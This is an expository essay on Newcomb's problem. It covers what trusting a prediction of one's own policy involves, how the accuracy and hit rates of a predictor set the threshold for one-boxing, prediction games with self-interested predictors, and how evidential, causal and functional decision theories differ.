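# When an Agent Can Trust, and Credibly Claim, That Its Policy Will Be Predicted Accurately

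## What does it mean to trust a prediction of one's own policy?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. A predictor forecasts what a subject will choose and acts on that forecast before the subject chooses, so what the subject can win depends on the forecast. Philosophers have argued over the problem since 1969. Many ordinary dealings are similar, such as when a bank lends to people it expects will repay, or a blackmailer looks for victims who seem likely to pay.

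### The two boxes

The subject faces two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000, and Box 2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The subject may take only Box 2, which the literature calls one-boxing, or both boxes, which it calls two-boxing. Before the subject chooses, the predictor predicts the choice. If it expects one-boxing, it puts the $1,000,000 in Box 2, and if it expects two-boxing, it leaves Box 2 empty. It does not touch the boxes again. The subject then chooses without having looked into Box 2.

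| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject takes only Box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Subject takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem specifies what each side knows. Gardner (1974), in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Robert Nozick's restatement, in which the subject knows all of these rules, the predictor knows that the subject knows them, and so on. The subject also has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, because it has correctly predicted the subject's choices in many other situations and many other people's choices in this one. Nozick added that Box 2 stays empty if the predictor expects the subject to let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide. Many later writers make Box 1 transparent. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, do so to make the case easier to explain, and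 they point out that this doesn't change its structure.

There are two simple ways to reason about the table. The first is that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever Box 2 contains. The second is that if the predictor is almost certainly right, a one-boxer almost certainly gets the million and a two-boxer almost certainly gets $1,000. Nozick thought both arguments powerful, and rival decision theories have since developed around them. Only the argument for one-boxing uses the subject's confidence in the predictor, so its strength depends on what it means to have that confidence.

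William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, invented the puzzle. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) dates it to 1960. Benford, who had written papers with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him, reports that Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas, never published it, and would himself have taken only the closed box. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in his 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which made it widely known among philosophers.

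### Three beliefs inside one act of trust

A subject who says "I trust the prediction" is expressing at least three beliefs, and may have good grounds for one of them and none for the others.

**The prediction tracks the choice.** Schmidtz and Wright quantify Nozick's "enormous confidence" by supposing a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. They read this as two conditional probabilities. If the subject takes one box, there is a 0.9 chance that the predictor foresaw it, and the same holds if the subject takes both. With these hit rates, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000.

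A record of 90 percent accuracy does not establish such hit rates. Suppose that nine people in ten take one box, and that a predictor writes "one box" for everybody. It is right 90 percent of the time, yet every two-boxer gets $1,001,000. Its forecasts carry no information about anyone's choice. Schmidtz and Wright mention a related warning from the philosopher Isaac Levi that "right 90 percent of the time" more naturally describes how often people do what the predictor said they would, which does not determine how often the predictor foresees what people do. To track a choice, a forecast has to vary with it, but it does not have to be perfect. *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, an essay on everyday versions of the puzzle, requires only that other people's knowledge correlate with the eventual act, so that someone who was going to act differently would have given off different signs. How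 strong the correlation must be depends on the stakes.

Trusting a prediction of one's own policy includes trusting that the predictor is responsive, meaning that it is disposed to act on its prediction in the way the subject expects. Newcomb's problem stipulates this, but real counterparties don't guarantee it. A bank may forecast an applicant's repayments very well and still refuse the loan because it has stopped lending in that town. A counterparty may also act on its forecast in a way the subject did not hope for. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes self-driving cars with a cautious style. Drivers who know that these cars rarely take risks may cut them off more often and give way to them less, and the paper cites reports of human drivers bullying timid cars in this way. These drivers predict the car's behavior accurately,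 and the car is worse off because of how they respond.

The record in Nozick's restatement covers this subject in other situations and other subjects in this situation, but not this subject in this situation, so the subject must still infer its own case from the record. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, thought that one-boxers skip that inference. He argued that they compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare what one given person would get from each choice. Nozick agreed that the difficulty lies in finding the right probability for the individual, and he left open whether it can be found from the group figures.

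A predictor's accuracy across a group does not guarantee its accuracy about one person. A predictor that uses only age and occupation could do well across a large group and still miss how a particular person differs from others of the same age and occupation. The subject also often knows something about itself that may not be in the predictor's data, such as a recent change of mind. Schmidtz and Wright show how such further knowledge can change a choice in Newcomb's problem. If the two averages were all they knew for certain, they would take one box. If the opaque box then became transparent, they would take both, because they could see that the contents did not depend on their act and the averages would no longer be relevant.

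### Two claims that need support

In many dealings, one party claims that the prediction is accurate. The predictor may tell the subject, "I have predicted you correctly," or the subject may tell the predictor, "You will predict me correctly, so you can rely on me." Both claims are about the same prediction, but the subject and the predictor would need different evidence to be convinced.

Lending offers an example of each. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a United States regulator, defines a credit score in *What is a credit score?* as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time. A formula computes the score from the person's credit report, and companies use it to decide whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer who says "we know how you would handle this debt" is making the predictor's claim. To support it, the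 bank could show how its past forecasts turned out. But a bank that turns away everyone it expects to default never learns whether they would have repaid. Its records show how many approved borrowers repaid, which is the figure Levi warned about, but give little evidence of how many good payers it refused.

A borrower, as the subject of the prediction, might tell the bank, "Look into my affairs as closely as you like, and you will see that I repay." This asserts both that the borrower is easy to predict and that a correct prediction would be favourable. Either can be true without the other. A man who has defaulted on every loan can honestly say that the bank will predict him correctly, while a freelance musician who always pays in the end may be reliable but very hard to forecast. Accuracy alone therefore gives the bank no reason to lend. It does give a good borrower a reason to want the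 bank to look, but a bad borrower has a reason to make the same claim and hope that the bank doesn't check.

Announcing that a prediction is correct or inviting inspection achieves little, because inaccurate or dishonest forecasters can do the same. A claim is credible only if the hearer has reason to believe it, either because a false claim would harm the speaker or be impossible to make, or because the hearer can check it.

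People often predict one another without anyone making a claim about it. *Newcomblike problems are the norm* gives an example from Google, where its writer needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project and pitched it to each of them a little differently, according to what he expected would appeal. The team leads were the subjects of his predictions, though they may never have thought of themselves that way. The essay also observes that people seldom decide whom to hire, live with or do business with before "getting to know each other", which means building a model of how the other person makes decisions.

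### Acts and policies

An act is what an agent does on one occasion, while a policy specifies what it would do in each situation it may face. Paying the March loan instalment is an act. The borrower's policy also covers what they would do if they lost their job in April or the bank made a mistake in their favour. Most of these situations will never arise, but a lender who cares about the whole term of the loan still has to predict what the borrower would do in them. A blackmailer likewise has to predict how a victim would respond to a threat before making it.

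Bell and colleagues, who study machine-learning agents, define a policy as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. They then write down a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor responds to the policy itself. Let *p* be the probability with which the subject's policy takes one box, let the predictor fill the opaque box with probability *p*, and let the full box be worth 10 and the other box 5. Taking one box then yields 10*p* on average and taking both yields 10*p* + 5. Under any fixed policy, then, two-boxing is the better act by 5. The average yield of the policy as a whole is

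*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which rises from 5, for a subject that always takes both boxes, to 10, for a subject that always takes one. A ranking of acts under a fixed policy and a ranking of whole policies come out opposite ways. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem the predictor forecasts the act, and the subject cannot randomise in a way that the predictor fails to foresee. They consider their own version more realistic for computer programs, which can at least imitate random choice while their source code gives away the odds.

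*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024; CDT is causal decision theory) uses a more general notation that covers anything whose behaviour depends on the subject's policy, which it calls a "dependant". If the subject's policy is π₀, dependant *j* follows the policy π*ⱼ* = *Fⱼ*(π₀), where *Fⱼ* is its dependence function. When *Fⱼ* returns its input unchanged, the dependant follows the same policy as the subject and is in effect a copy of it.

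Most predictors are less accurate than an exact copy of the agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) models a predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, that predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α), where *p* is the policy's probability of one-boxing. At α = 1 this equals *p*, so the prediction follows the policy exactly. At α = 0.5 it equals one half whatever the policy is. The factor 2α − 1 measures how much the prediction changes when the policy changes, so it expresses the tracking belief as a number.

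### Best responses, equilibrium and commitment

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, most real predictors have a stake in the outcome. Discussing them requires a few terms from game theory, which the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates. Each of two players can give up *c* to provide the other with a benefit *b*, where *b* > *c* > 0. A player who does this cooperates, and a player who refuses defects. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

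| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Defect | *b* | 0 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here defection is the best response to both cooperation and defection, since it saves *c* either way. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, that are all best responses to one another, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium of this game is mutual defection, which gives each player a payoff of 0, while mutual cooperation would give each *b* − *c*.

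The game closely resembles Newcomb's problem. Adding *c* to every payoff and setting *b* at $1,000,000 and *c* at $1,000 gives Newcomb's payoff table, with the other player's cooperation in place of the full box. Schmidtz and Wright present the game in this form, though they decline to call the two problems equivalent. If the other player cooperates exactly when it predicts cooperation, it acts as Newcomb's predictor does, except that it bears the cost of cooperating.

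An agent can change the outcome of a game by committing to a policy, which means removing or penalising its later options so that it will carry the policy out. Suppose that one player, the leader, can commit itself before the other, the follower, moves, and that the follower sees the commitment and makes its best response. If the leader commits to cooperating unconditionally, it loses *c*, because the follower still does best by defecting. If the leader instead commits to the policy "cooperate if the follower has cooperated, otherwise defect", the follower gets *b* − *c* by cooperating and nothing by defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the leader also receives *b* − *c*. Without the commitment, the leader would do best to defect even after the follower had cooperated, and a follower who foresaw this would not cooperate.

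A follower that can accurately predict the leader's policy does not need to watch the leader commit to it. Some readers saw Newcomb's subject as such a leader. Robert Heppe, another of Gardner's correspondents, wrote that the situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". Nozick replied that anyone who offers such a parallel should explain why the original case seems so much less clear. Wolpert and Benford trace the difficulty to the story, which they say fits two different games. In one, the predictor sets the chance of each prediction *given* the subject's choice, so the subject in effect moves first and does best to take one box if the predictor is accurate. In the other, the predictor sets those chances unconditionally, the subject chooses independently of the prediction, and taking both boxes is best. They prove that the two descriptions cannot both hold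 in general, and argue that Newcomb's story leaves open which one is meant.

Other correspondents tried to influence the prediction without committing themselves. They wrote that if the predictor made its forecast only after they had begun to think about the problem, they would do their best to decide on one box while it was watching. Some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they "gave the predictor too little credit". A resolution the subject can still drop leaves every option open, and a trustworthy predictor would also foresee the change of mind.

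## How accurate must the prediction be, and accurate in what sense?

Nozick's predictor is almost certain to be right, but the argument for taking one box also works with a much less accurate predictor. Whether a predictor is accurate enough depends on the sums in the boxes and on two probabilities. Let *h1* be the chance that the prediction is right given that the subject takes one box, and *h2* the chance that it is right given that the subject takes both.

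### The threshold

Let *M* be the prize that the opaque box may hold and *K* the sure amount in the other box. Suppose that the subject treats its own choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, and compares what it can expect to win given each choice. Philosophers call this way of deciding evidential decision theory. A one-boxer finds the prize with probability *h1*, so one-boxing is worth *h1* × *M*. A two-boxer always gets *K*, and also finds the prize if the predictor was wrong, which has probability 1 − *h2*. One-boxing is therefore worth more when

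*h1* × *M* > *K* + (1 − *h2*) × *M*, which rearranges to *h1* + *h2* − 1 > *K*/*M*.

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the informativeness of the prediction, *J*, which equals the chance of a full box for one-boxers minus the chance of a full box for two-boxers. A perfect predictor has *J* = 1, and *J* = 0 means that the box is equally likely to be full whichever choice the subject makes. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Shafir and Tversky told participants that 92 percent of earlier one-boxers had found the prize, against 17 percent of two-boxers. The claim was false, but it gave participants the two rates needed to calculate *J*, which would be 0.92 − 0.17 = 0.75. The prize was 250 points and the certain amount was 20 points, so *J* only had to exceed 20/250 = 0.08 to satisfy the inequality.

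If both hit rates equal *p*, then *J* = 2*p* − 1 and the condition becomes *p* > (1 + *K*/*M*)/2.

| Sure amount *K* | Prize *M* | *J* must exceed | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| $1 | $10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| $1 | $3 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| $5 | $10 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A predictor that is right 60 percent of the time is easily accurate enough when the boxes hold the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, but not when they hold $1 and $3. If the sure amount, *K*, is at least as large as the amount that depends on the prediction, *M*, the subject has no reason to give up *K* even when the predictor is perfect.

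*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (David Lewis, 1979) shows that one-boxing has the higher expected value when the subject considers the prediction reliable enough. Lewis measured this reliability by averaging the subject's degrees of belief that the prediction is right, conditional on taking one box and on taking both. The average must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the thousand to the million. This threshold is 0.5005, which Lewis called "not a very high standard of reliability". It is low enough that another person in the same position could serve as the predictor, even without closely resembling the subject. Lewis would have taken both boxes at any level of reliability, because the choice has no effect on whether the million is there.

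Nozick expected opinions to divide only when the predictor was close to certain. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. But the calculation at 0.6 still gives $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two, so anyone who accepts the calculation at 0.99 should also accept it at 0.6. Neal thinks many people would take one box at 0.6, and he points out that philosophers often discuss the problem with predictors that are right only 90 or 95 percent of the time.

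The same threshold holds when the predictor reads the subject's policy rather than its act. In the model from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the prize is $10 and one-boxing becomes the best policy once accuracy passes 0.55. The formula gives the same threshold for a sure amount of $1. At exactly 0.55, every rate of one-boxing earns the same average reward.

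### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

People usually state accuracy as one number, the share of all predictions that were right. If a fraction *q* of subjects take one box, this share is *q* × *h1* + (1 − *q*) × *h2*. It gives more weight to the hit rate for the more common choice, whereas *J* weights the two hit rates equally.

If 90 percent of people take one box, a predictor that always predicts "one box" has an overall accuracy of 0.9, but its hit rates are *h1* = 1 for one-boxers and *h2* = 0 for two-boxers, so *J* = 0. A subject who uses 0.9 for both hit rates will expect one box to pay far more, when two boxes pay $1,000 more.

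A predictor can even become more informative while its overall accuracy falls. Neal describes a population of two groups. In the larger group, which is 80 percent of the population, 5 percent of people take one box. In the smaller group 55 percent do, so 15 percent of the whole population take one box. The table compares three rules a predictor could follow.

| Predictor's rule | Overall accuracy | *h1* | *h2* | *J* |
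|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "two boxes" of everybody | 85% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Say whatever most people in the subject's group do | 87% | 0.733 | 0.894 | 0.63 |
| As above, but say "one box" of a random 13.9% of the larger group | 77% | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.54 |

The group rule is only two percentage points more accurate than the constant rule, but it raises *J* from 0 to 0.63. Neal includes a random element in the last rule to make the two hit rates equal, as the standard problem requires. This lowers overall accuracy by ten points, to eight points below the constant rule, but the forecasts still carry plenty of information about the choice.

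According to Neal, Levi, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975), took the predictor's reliability to mean overall accuracy and concluded that the problem does not determine an answer. Neal replies that the problem should specify both hit rates, which measure the predictor's skill however many people choose each way. That settles how to state the problem, but it doesn't help a subject who has only the overall figure. Neal also quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who at first saw no puzzle in a predictor that was right 90 percent of the time, because he thought almost everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could simply predict that of everyone. He was wrong about what people choose, but a predictor that made the same prediction for everyone would indeed be uninformative.

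### Does the population's hit rate apply to this subject?

So far *h1* and *h2* have been frequencies in a population. The subject can apply them to its own case only if, given its choice, nothing it knows bears on whether the prediction is right. Neal requires this of any genuine Newcomb problem.

Neal illustrates a failure of the condition with a story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger. An oracle named Cassandra is right 99 percent of the time. The only question Cassandra asks one contestant is whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. The student takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and regrets nothing. Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing, seem to be making fun of her, but Neal defends her. Her classmates jeer at one-boxers, so before making up her own mind she can work out what Cassandra must have predicted. For her the opaque box might as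 well be transparent, and she can't infer from the 99 percent figure what her own choice would reveal.

Differences between groups can easily produce this situation. The essay *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that philosophers favor two-boxing by almost three to one, while members of the internet forum Less Wrong favor one-boxing by nine to one. In a pool with equal numbers from each group, a predictor that guessed "two boxes" for every philosopher and "one box" for every forum member would have hit rates of about 0.78 for one-boxers and 0.88 for two-boxers, giving a *J* of 0.66. That score comes entirely from telling the groups apart. The predictor makes the same guess for everyone in a group, so *J* is zero for a subject who knows the rule and its own group.

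Neal proves that a subject who does not know which group the predictor has put it in can use the population's hit rates. Such ignorance is plausible if the groups depend on brain volume or gene variants, and less so if they depend on age or birthplace. Subjects who know their group but have no idea how its members tend to choose are often in nearly the same position, because they learn little from the label.

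Private knowledge is harder to deal with. Neal considers a predictor with both hit rates at 0.7 that sorts people into two equally large groups, and a subject who also knows whether it has some trait that the predictor has not recorded. The subject starts with no view on how the groups or the trait affect people's choices. If half the population has the trait, the subject should still put the chance of a correct prediction at 0.7. If only one person in five has it, a subject with the trait should lower the figure to about 0.56, because the predictor's record mostly reflects its success with people who lack the trait.

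Whether this difference in accuracy matters depends on the stakes. With both hit rates at 0.56, *J* is about 0.12. The usual sums require only 0.001, so the subject with the rare trait still does better by taking one box. When the boxes hold $1 and $3, *J* has to exceed 0.333. The population's hit rate of 0.7 gives *J* = 0.4, which favours taking one box, but the subject's own rate of 0.56 favours taking both. Small doubts about being typical can therefore reverse the decision when the sure amount is a sizeable fraction of the prize, but hardly ever when it is a thousandth of the prize.

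A very high hit rate also limits how inaccurate the predictor can be about an unusual group. Suppose a fraction *s* of all one-boxers share the subject's peculiarity. Even if all the predictor's errors about one-boxers fall on these people, its hit rate for them must be at least 1 − (1 − *h1*)/*s*. If *s* = 0.05, an *h1* of 0.999 guarantees a hit rate of 0.98, but an *h1* of 0.9 guarantees nothing, because the predictor could miss every one of them. However, a person can always describe themselves in enough detail to belong to a class of one, for which the formula guarantees nothing at any *h1* below 1. Neal suggests that a predictor could discourage such reasoning by using narrow categories, in which characteristics that seem unusual may be common, or by keeping its categories secret.

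A subject's knowledge of its own policy can have the same effect. Suppose that half of all subjects take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell perfectly which policy each subject follows. It predicts the more likely act, so both its hit rates are 0.8. A subject who has settled on the first policy knows that the prediction was "one box", whichever act its randomising device then selects. For that subject, *h1* = 1, *h2* = 0 and the act provides no evidence about the prediction. For a subject still choosing between the policies, the prediction will match the policy it chooses, so the first is worth $1,000,200 on average and the second $800.

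Ignorance can also raise a subject's *J*, even when the predictor is constant. Neal imagines a predictor that makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most people do. Subjects know that 90 percent of people make the same choice, but not which one. A subject who considers itself typical and finds itself taking one box should be 90 percent confident that most people do the same, and that the box is full. This subject's *J* is 0.8, although *J* calculated from the predictor's record would be zero. Once the subject learns which choice is more common, its own *J* also drops to zero. Neal finds it obvious that one should take both boxes here, and uses the case to argue against treating choices as evidence in the standard problem too.

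### When the predictor has something at stake

In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) study two-player games in which the predictor has preferences of its own. The subject chooses between *s1* and *s2*, and the predictor between *t1* and *t2*. The predictor does best by playing *t1* against *s1* and *t2* against *s2*, so it has no dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other player does), and a forecast of the subject's choice is useful to it. The forecast is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the subject makes. The subject's payoffs are as follows.

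| | Predictor expects *s1* and plays *t1* | Predictor expects *s2* and plays *t2* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject plays *s1* | a₁₁ | a₁₂ |
| Subject plays *s2* | a₂₁ | a₂₂ |

Playing *s1* yields *p*a₁₁ + (1 − *p*)a₁₂ on average, and playing *s2* yields *p*a₂₂ + (1 − *p*)a₂₁. Define *D1* = a₂₁ − a₁₂, the subject's advantage from *s2* when the prediction is wrong, and *D2* = a₁₁ − a₂₂, its advantage from *s1* when the prediction is right. Then *s1* is better when *p* × *D2* > (1 − *p*) × *D1*. If both differences are positive, this means

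*p* > *D1*/(*D1* + *D2*).

In Newcomb's problem, *D1* is *M* + *K* and *D2* is *M* − *K*, so the threshold is again 0.5005. If *D1* is negative and *D2* is positive, the subject should play *s1* at any accuracy. If the signs are reversed, it should always play *s2*. If both are negative, *s1* is better only when *p* is below the threshold.

Brams and Kilgour's game 46 is an example. The subject's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

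| | *t1* | *t2* |
|---|---|---|
| *s1* | 3, 4 | 2, 1 |
| *s2* | 4, 2 | 1, 3 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each cell one player would gain by switching. If the ranks also serve as payoffs, *D1* and *D2* are both 2, and any accuracy above 1/2 makes *s1* the better choice. If the subject's best outcome is instead worth 9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the ranking is unchanged, but *D1* rises to 7 and the threshold to 7/9, or about 0.78. The order of someone's preferences therefore doesn't determine how accurate a prediction of their behaviour must be.

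Separate hit rates matter even more in this version. With 9 as the best payoff, *s1* is better when *h1* + 8 × *h2* > 7, so a point of accuracy about subjects who play *s2* counts eight times as much as a point about those who play *s1*. A predictor with *h1* = 0.5 and *h2* = 0.85 (*J* = 0.35) is therefore accurate enough, while one with *h1* = 0.99 and *h2* = 0.7 (*J* = 0.69) is not. *J* alone suffices in Newcomb's problem because a wrong prediction changes the subject's winnings by the same amount, *M*, whichever choice the subject makes. *Studying Topology of Time Lines Graph leads to an alternative approach* (2019) states the condition for arbitrary positive payoffs, using two separate probabilities, and draws it as a line through the possible pairs of hit rates, with the perfect predictor on one side and the random predictor on the other.

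Brams and Kilgour then ask how often good prediction can improve on the standard game-theoretic outcome. There are 57 distinct games in which two players with two choices each strictly rank the outcomes and no outcome is best for both. In 32 of them, at most one player has a dominant strategy. Brams and Kilgour call an outcome cooperative if it gives each player at least its second-best result and neither player could do better without harming the other. In eight of the 32 games, a sufficiently accurate prediction supports a cooperative outcome that is not an equilibrium. Five of the eight, including game 46, have no equilibrium in which the players make definite choices, and if ranks serve as payoffs, their threshold is 1/2. The other three have a single equilibrium that is worse for both players, and a threshold of 3/4. In these three, the subject has to give up a dominant strategy, as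 a one-boxer does. The eight do not include Chicken, where a perfect predictor can end up worse off than the subject. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

One of the three is game 27, which Brams and Kilgour apply to Iran's choice of whether to develop nuclear weapons and Israel's choice of whether to attack. Iran, the subject, gets 4 if it develops weapons and Israel holds back, 3 if it abstains and Israel holds back, 2 if it develops weapons and Israel attacks, and 1 if it abstains and Israel attacks. When Israel's predictions are right 90 percent of the time, abstaining gives Iran an expected payoff of 2.8 and developing weapons gives it 2.2. Iran therefore abstains, and both sides do better on average than at the equilibrium, where Iran develops weapons and Israel attacks. The cooperative outcome is still not assured, because one time in ten Israel predicts wrongly and attacks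 even though Iran has abstained.

### What these games assume

Brams and Kilgour assume that the predictor acts on its prediction, and that the subject knows this and knows *p*, but not the prediction itself. They don't specify how the predictor makes its predictions.

If the predictor acts on its forecast only a fraction *r* of the time and otherwise makes a fixed choice, the informativeness of its behaviour falls from *J* to *r* × *J*. In game 27, the subject has a reason to abstain only if this product exceeds 0.5. A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time has a *J* of 0.8, so it must act on its forecasts more than 62.5 percent of the time. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not a prediction game by this definition, because a predictor there would defect whatever it foresaw, which makes *r* zero.

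A self-interested predictor might not act on its forecasts even in the eight games. If Israel knows Iran's payoffs and concludes that Iran will certainly abstain, it should hold back every time, which is worth 4 to it, whereas acting on a forecast that is sometimes wrong is worth only 3.8. But if Israel always holds back, Iran does better by developing weapons. Brams and Kilgour avoid this problem by stipulating that the predictor acts on its forecast, and they allow for the possibility that only the subject knows its own payoffs.

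The subject's knowledge of *p* matters just as much. A subject in game 27 that believes the predictor is right 60 percent of the time will play its dominant strategy even if the true figure is 90 percent, so the predictor's accuracy will not bring about cooperation. If the subject instead believes 90 percent when the true figure is 60, it abstains and averages 2.2 when it could have averaged 2.8. Estimating these rates from a record of past predictions is a separate problem.

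### The Cuban missile crisis

Brams and Kilgour also apply their model to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States, as predictor, chooses between a blockade and an air strike, and the Soviet Union chooses between withdrawing its nuclear missiles from Cuba and keeping them there. With the rankings they propose, no outcome is an equilibrium and the threshold is 1/2. In their account, Kennedy correctly predicted that a blockade would be enough, and the Soviet leaders, aware of American intelligence capabilities, withdrew the missiles.

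This illustrates the model but does not test it. Brams and Kilgour base the American rankings partly on what the participants said, and they acknowledge that the two governments exchanged messages throughout the crisis rather than each making one independent choice. They don't estimate *p*, saying only that Kennedy acted after "predicting, or at least hoping" that the blockade would work. With a threshold of 1/2, the Soviet withdrawal would fit the model even if American forecasts had been only slightly better than a coin toss. Brams had already explained the same outcome with his theory of moves, and other scholars have modelled the crisis differently. *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Zagare, 2014) surveys several attempts to model it, and *'We Haven’t Got But One More Day'* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) treats it as a game of Chicken in which both sides lost control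 over the risk of catastrophe.

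## Should a trusted prediction change the choice, and does it?

A subject may be sure that both hit rates are 0.99 and still ask why that should affect its choice. An evidential reasoner takes one box when *J* > *K*/*M*. Causal decision theorists reject the comparison behind that threshold and take both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

### One accuracy figure, three calculations

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes three rival decision theories as versions of one rule. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every outcome by how probable that outcome would be if it performed the act, then adds up the results. It performs the act with the highest total. The theories disagree about what "if" means here, and so about which probabilities to use.

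An evidential reasoner calculates expected payoffs using probabilities conditional on the act. With the usual Newcomb payoffs and a predictor that is right 99% of the time for each choice, the reasoner expects $990,000 from taking one box and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 from taking both.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities of outcomes in this theory depend on the options causally and not merely evidentially, so a causal reasoner counts only what the act would bring about. Let *f* be the probability, in the subject's opinion, that the opaque box is full. The act cannot change the contents, so *f* is the same whether the subject takes one box or both. One box is worth *f* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth *f* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. A subject that trusts the predictor and expects to take both boxes will put *f* near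 0.01. Trust in the predictor changes how much this subject expects to win but not what it chooses, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at any value of *f*.

A functional reasoner treats its decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would have the best results wherever someone computes that procedure. An accurate predictor has a model of the procedure, so when the reasoner supposes that its procedure yields "one box", it also supposes that the predictor's model very probably did too. It therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential reasoner, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the reasoner and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other.

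### Does self-knowledge remove the evidence?

One-boxers can point out that about 990 of every 1,000 people who take one box become millionaires, compared with about 10 of every 1,000 who take both. Philosophers call this challenge to causal decision theory "Why ain'cha rich?", and a character in the dialogue *Newcomb University* makes a similar argument. Causal theorists, including the philosopher James Joyce, reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. A typical two-boxer faces an empty box and takes all the money available, while a typical one-boxer faces a full box and gains nothing by turning down the other $1,000.

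Evidential reasoning looks worse in a medical case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of them a fatal cancer. Only 1 percent of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the evidential expected values are $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking, the same as in Newcomb's problem. Evidential reasoning therefore recommends abstaining, even though abstaining does not lower anyone's risk of cancer.

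Ellery Eells answered such cases with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion influences smoking by way of a felt desire, the "tickle". Someone who notices the desire has already learned what it reveals about the lesion, and lighting a cigarette reveals nothing more. If *D* describes the agent's beliefs and desires, then

*P*(lesion | smoke, *D*) = *P*(lesion | abstain, *D*),

and the evidential reasoner can smoke with a clear conscience.

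By the same defence, an evidential reasoner that trusts the predictor would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it knew itself well enough. If the predictor relied on the reasoner's beliefs and desires, and the reasoner knows what these are, then its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. *J* is then zero for the reasoner, however large it is in the predictor's record, so the reasoner loses its reason to take one box.

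But "well enough" is a demanding condition, because the subject has to know everything relevant that the predictor used. Suppose nine in ten of the people who feel drawn to one box go on to take it. The predictor foresees one in a hundred of those who will change their minds, and expects all the others to take one box. For a subject that knows it feels drawn to one box, *h1* = 1 and *h2* = 0.01, so *J* is only 0.01, but that is ten times what the usual sums require. The evidential argument therefore still holds if the predictor notices slightly more than the subject can find by introspection, at least when the prize is this much larger than the sure amount.

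Eells thought that an ideal deliberator would keep gaining self-knowledge until its acts were evidence only of what it believed they would cause. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues that his defence of evidential decision theory fails even if he was right about this. Once deliberation has removed the extra evidence, evidential and causal reasoners agree whenever the rational act is dominant, as causal theorists say two-boxing is. But some Newcomb-like problems have no dominant act, and in those, the deliberation Eells described would not always lead to the right act.

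### The case for holding the prediction fixed

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) words Newcomb's problem so that the agent gets the box with the possible fortune in any case, and decides only whether to take a small sum as well. This wording makes the causal argument for taking both hard to resist. In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) mentions an older argument for the same point, from George Schlesinger. An observer who could see into the opaque box and wished the subject well would recommend taking both boxes, whether the opaque one was full or empty.

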